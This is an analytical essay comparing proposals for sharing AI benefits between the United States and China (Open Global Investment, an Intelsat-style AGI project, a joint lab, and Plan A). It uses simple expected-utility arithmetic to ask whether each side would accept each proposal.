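Chip sales are the closest the United States has come to sharing AI with China. In late 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the best available, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. After the November summit he said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. The second policy conflicts with three of the proposals below, which would put American-run data centres in other countries. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued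 positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Chinese officials talk more about sharing, but in general terms. In May a foreign ministry spokesman said that China and the United States should make AI serve the "common well-being of the international community", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China has made its concrete offers to other countries. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South. When Xi met Trump in November, he asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and on keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

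### Help for countries that were never in the race

Most research on sharing AI's benefits also concerns poorer countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that leading countries could share. They could provide the means of developing AI, such as computing power and training, perhaps through a common pool like the one European countries run for particle physics at CERN. They could provide cheap access to finished systems. Or they could send money, for example through a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays dividends internationally.

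Some motives for sharing AI are altruistic, such as helping poor countries to grow or to develop their own technology. Others are strategic, as a leading country might offer AI to governments that follow its safety standards or help to enforce its export controls. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the report, add that sharing could make "losing" the race seem less harmful, which is the insurance motive. But most recipients had no chance of winning, so they cannot promise the donor anything in return if it loses.

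A selfish donor would pay only while it wanted the recipients' cooperation. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare this kind of sharing to foreign aid, as a way for the United States and China to compete for influence. They suggest that India could demand better terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. India would lose that bargaining power once the winner stopped needing customers. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leading country could use the recipients' dependence to coerce them.

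Deliberate sharing may also be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. If AI does spread this way, it would enrich even the losing power, so great powers would have less to insure against, though still a lot.

The UN's plans are modest. In 2024 its AI Advisory Body proposed an international scientific panel and help with skills and infrastructure, and in 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the dialogue could host talks about sharing the gains from AI, but it has no money of its own to distribute and no power to make the United States or China pay.

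### Benefits or power

Some writers distinguish between sharing benefits, such as money or monitored access to a model, and sharing power. The two overlap, since a large enough payment that nobody can take back is also a source of power. A leader will share benefits more readily, partly because it can usually stop providing them. For the same reason, a rival that has to give up its own programme will probably insist on a share of power.

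Four proposals involve rival powers directly.

| Proposal | What countries would share | When | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Profits and votes in AI companies | From the day they buy shares | Property law and the interests of other shareholders |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Ownership of an American-led project, and access to its models | During development, with new terms soon after AGI | Kill switches and divided control of the models |
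| Joint US-China laboratory | Models, profits, control and computing power | As each model appears | Each country has its own copy |
| "AI 2040: Plan A" | Research, access to models and the pace of growth | From the late 2020s to about 2040 | Inspections and the threat to destroy chips |

### Buying a share of the winner

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is the proposal closest to current practice. It would let people and governments everywhere, including rival governments, buy shares in the companies building AGI. One country might own up to about 20% of a company. Shares with extra votes could go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

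If China owned 20% of an American company that won the whole prize, it would have 2,000 units after losing the race instead of 1. If it also kept its own programme, had even odds of winning and had logarithmic utility, its certainty equivalent would rise from 100 units to about 4,470. The American certainty equivalent would fall from 100 to about 89, before counting what China paid for the shares, because the United States would have given up part of its winnings without insuring itself against losing. If each country owned 20% of the other's winning company, both would value the race at 4,000 units, so the deal would not require altruism.

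China would have to open its own companies to American investors for this to work. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, the Chinese government limits foreign investment, and critics of Bostrom's model doubt that it would respect investors' property rights.

The shares could also become too expensive for China. At even odds, a 20% stake in the American programme would pay 1,000 units on average, but China has only 10 units today. It could afford the stake only while investors doubted that AI would be worth nearly so much. Early buyers could get a lot of insurance cheaply, until growing evidence for a large prize pushed up the price.

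Whether the winner would pay depends on who could stop it from confiscating the shares. Bostrom hopes that many powerful Americans would also own shares and would resist any seizure that threatened property rights in general. But a government can single out a foreign state, as Western governments did in 2022 when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and left their own citizens' investments alone. Bostrom also suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. That would help only if those governments could keep the data centres from a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

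He does not expect owning shares to persuade America's rivals to abandon their own programmes now, although it might make those programmes slightly less urgent. He also considers whether the scheme would be unnecessary if the winner were slightly generous, but thinks a visible stake in AI companies may reassure governments more than the remote prospect of such generosity.

### An American majority

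In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes a single project with several governments as owners. He takes the idea from Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. The United States would own 52%. Eight allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would own 15% between them, and other countries and companies could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to countries that stopped training the most advanced models independently.

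MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to let China be a founder. China could instead buy a stake, or stop its own frontier training and receive part of the 10%. The project would divide half of that portion equally among countries and half by population, so China would get roughly 0.9% of the whole, or about 89 units. With logarithmic utility, China would accept this instead of racing if its chance of winning were below about 49%. With square-root utility, the threshold would be about 8.5%. The first figure is hard to believe, because it implies that a great power would give up an almost even chance of winning for less than 1% of the total. An American negotiator who assumed logarithmic utility could badly misjudge what China would accept.

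The founders would get much better protection than China. Each founder's leader would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Even if it did, China would have no switch and no part of the weights, so its dividends would depend on Japan's or Germany's willingness to confront the United States for it.

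Another problem is that the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is only an interim agreement. The members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, so they would renegotiate just when the United States might no longer need the others. The original Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. It started in 1964 with an American majority, and the permanent agreement of 1971 capped any member's vote at 40%. But a communications network is of little use without other countries, whereas a country with a decisive lead in AI might not need partners.

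### One laboratory with two owners

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues from risk aversion that if the United States and China are close in AI, they should stop racing and build it together. It compares their situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to call off the race.

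In that article, the countries jointly own a laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, and take equal shares of its profits through taxes. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) adds two important terms. The laboratory would develop one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models about equally, because the best model is little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

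Giving both countries the models and the chips to run them is much better insurance than a claim on future profits, because nobody would need to send the loser anything after the race. Selfish governments could agree to it, and neither would have to rely on the other's goodwill. Revenue from a tax on the joint laboratory's profits is easier to withhold, but losing it would matter less to a country that could use the same AI to grow its own economy.

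The arrangement fails if either country secretly builds something better. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, with the best researchers and most of both governments' AI spending. Inspectors would then need to look only for projects large enough to overtake it. But a country could send its second-best researchers, or use what it learned from the joint work at home. The equal split of computing power would also be hard to agree on. The United States has more advanced chips and works hard to keep them from China, but an equal split would require it to hand some over or leave them idle.

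Goldstein and Salib accept that a growing lead may bring disproportionately large rewards, but argue that the first steps ahead from a tie are worth the least, so two tied countries have little reason to take them. This is true of a small investment in getting ahead. But a government deciding whether to race at all has to consider the whole gamble, and if it wants dominance badly enough, the large rewards at the end may justify early steps that aren't worthwhile on their own. Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce therefore still depends on governments having diminishing returns to power.

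### Keeping the two countries level

Under Plan A, the United States and China would remain rivals, but each would be prevented from pulling ahead of the other. The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes how it would work. In the late 2020s the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and move these into data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, pausing in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. Around 2040 they hand some powers to AI systems if they have proved those systems safe.

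The companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, put it in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. This would let Chinese companies catch up. The governments would also keep their economies growing at the same pace. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be nine times the size of China's within a decade, so the plan confines AI-driven growth to zones that both sides monitor. Americans would receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 each in 2033, rising to $1.6 million by 2035. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but the United States and China would rely on equal progress instead of a payment from one to the other.

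Plan A would not require the United States or China to be altruistic, because each could cripple the other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada. This protection is strong while both countries depend on vulnerable chips, but it would not last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The plan has to reach its goal before then. It leaves the division of space to a later auction, and AI systems would control any force needed to uphold the result.

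A critic of the AI Futures Project calls this plan only half a deal, because it covers how the countries could punish each other but not how they would settle a dispute first. In the scenario, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban a dangerous training method. The critic adds that the threat may be unequal, because China could gain by destroying both countries' AI chips if its economy depended less on them. One of the plan's authors replied that even an unstructured arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better suggestions.

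### Why the leader might refuse

The most serious objection to Plan A concerns who would gain. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan appeals to China by giving it research, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, but a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections would not resolve this conflict, because they only show whether a country is keeping its promises.

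In the race for 10,000 units, two governments with logarithmic utility who agree on the odds can always find such terms, so Friedman seems too pessimistic. But that result assumes the treaty lasts. Friedman reports that the plan's proposers put the chance of its collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Suppose that failure means a new race in which China has caught up and each country has even odds. An American government with an 80% chance of winning today values the race at 1,585 units, but would value an equal split with a 48% chance of failure at only about 765. Even a promise of the entire prize would be worth only about 1,100 units to it, so it would refuse that too. China, which values today's race at about 6 units, would much prefer the equal split.

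Risk aversion therefore isn't enough if the treaty gives away the leader's advantage first. The United States would accept an equal split if the chance of failure were below about 29%. Even at a 48% chance of failure, it would accept if it could recover its 80% chance afterward, because the plan would then be worth about 2,880 units. The threat to destroy chips is supposed to prevent a new race, and a failure that left neither country able to race would hurt the leader less. Forethought worries about the opposite case, in which the threat fails and the large stock of chips built up under the plan makes AI advance explosively. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise have been about 10%, such a failure could make it much higher.

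China might also refuse. The critic who calls Plan A half a deal estimates that the United States leads in AI models by about eight months. But the critic notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not expect to lose. The plan's author replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders may prefer weaker AI that they fully control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. An American president would face other obstacles, including the Senate, the courts and the private owners of the data centres.

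Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. He suggests warnings about incidents, common tests for catastrophic capabilities and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. The United States and China have begun to discuss measures similar to the first two. Reversible steps would let the leading country keep its advantage if the talks failed, so it would have much less reason to refuse. But they would leave the proceeds undivided while the race continued. If the American chance of winning rose above about 92% in the meantime, even a government with logarithmic utility would no longer accept half the proceeds.
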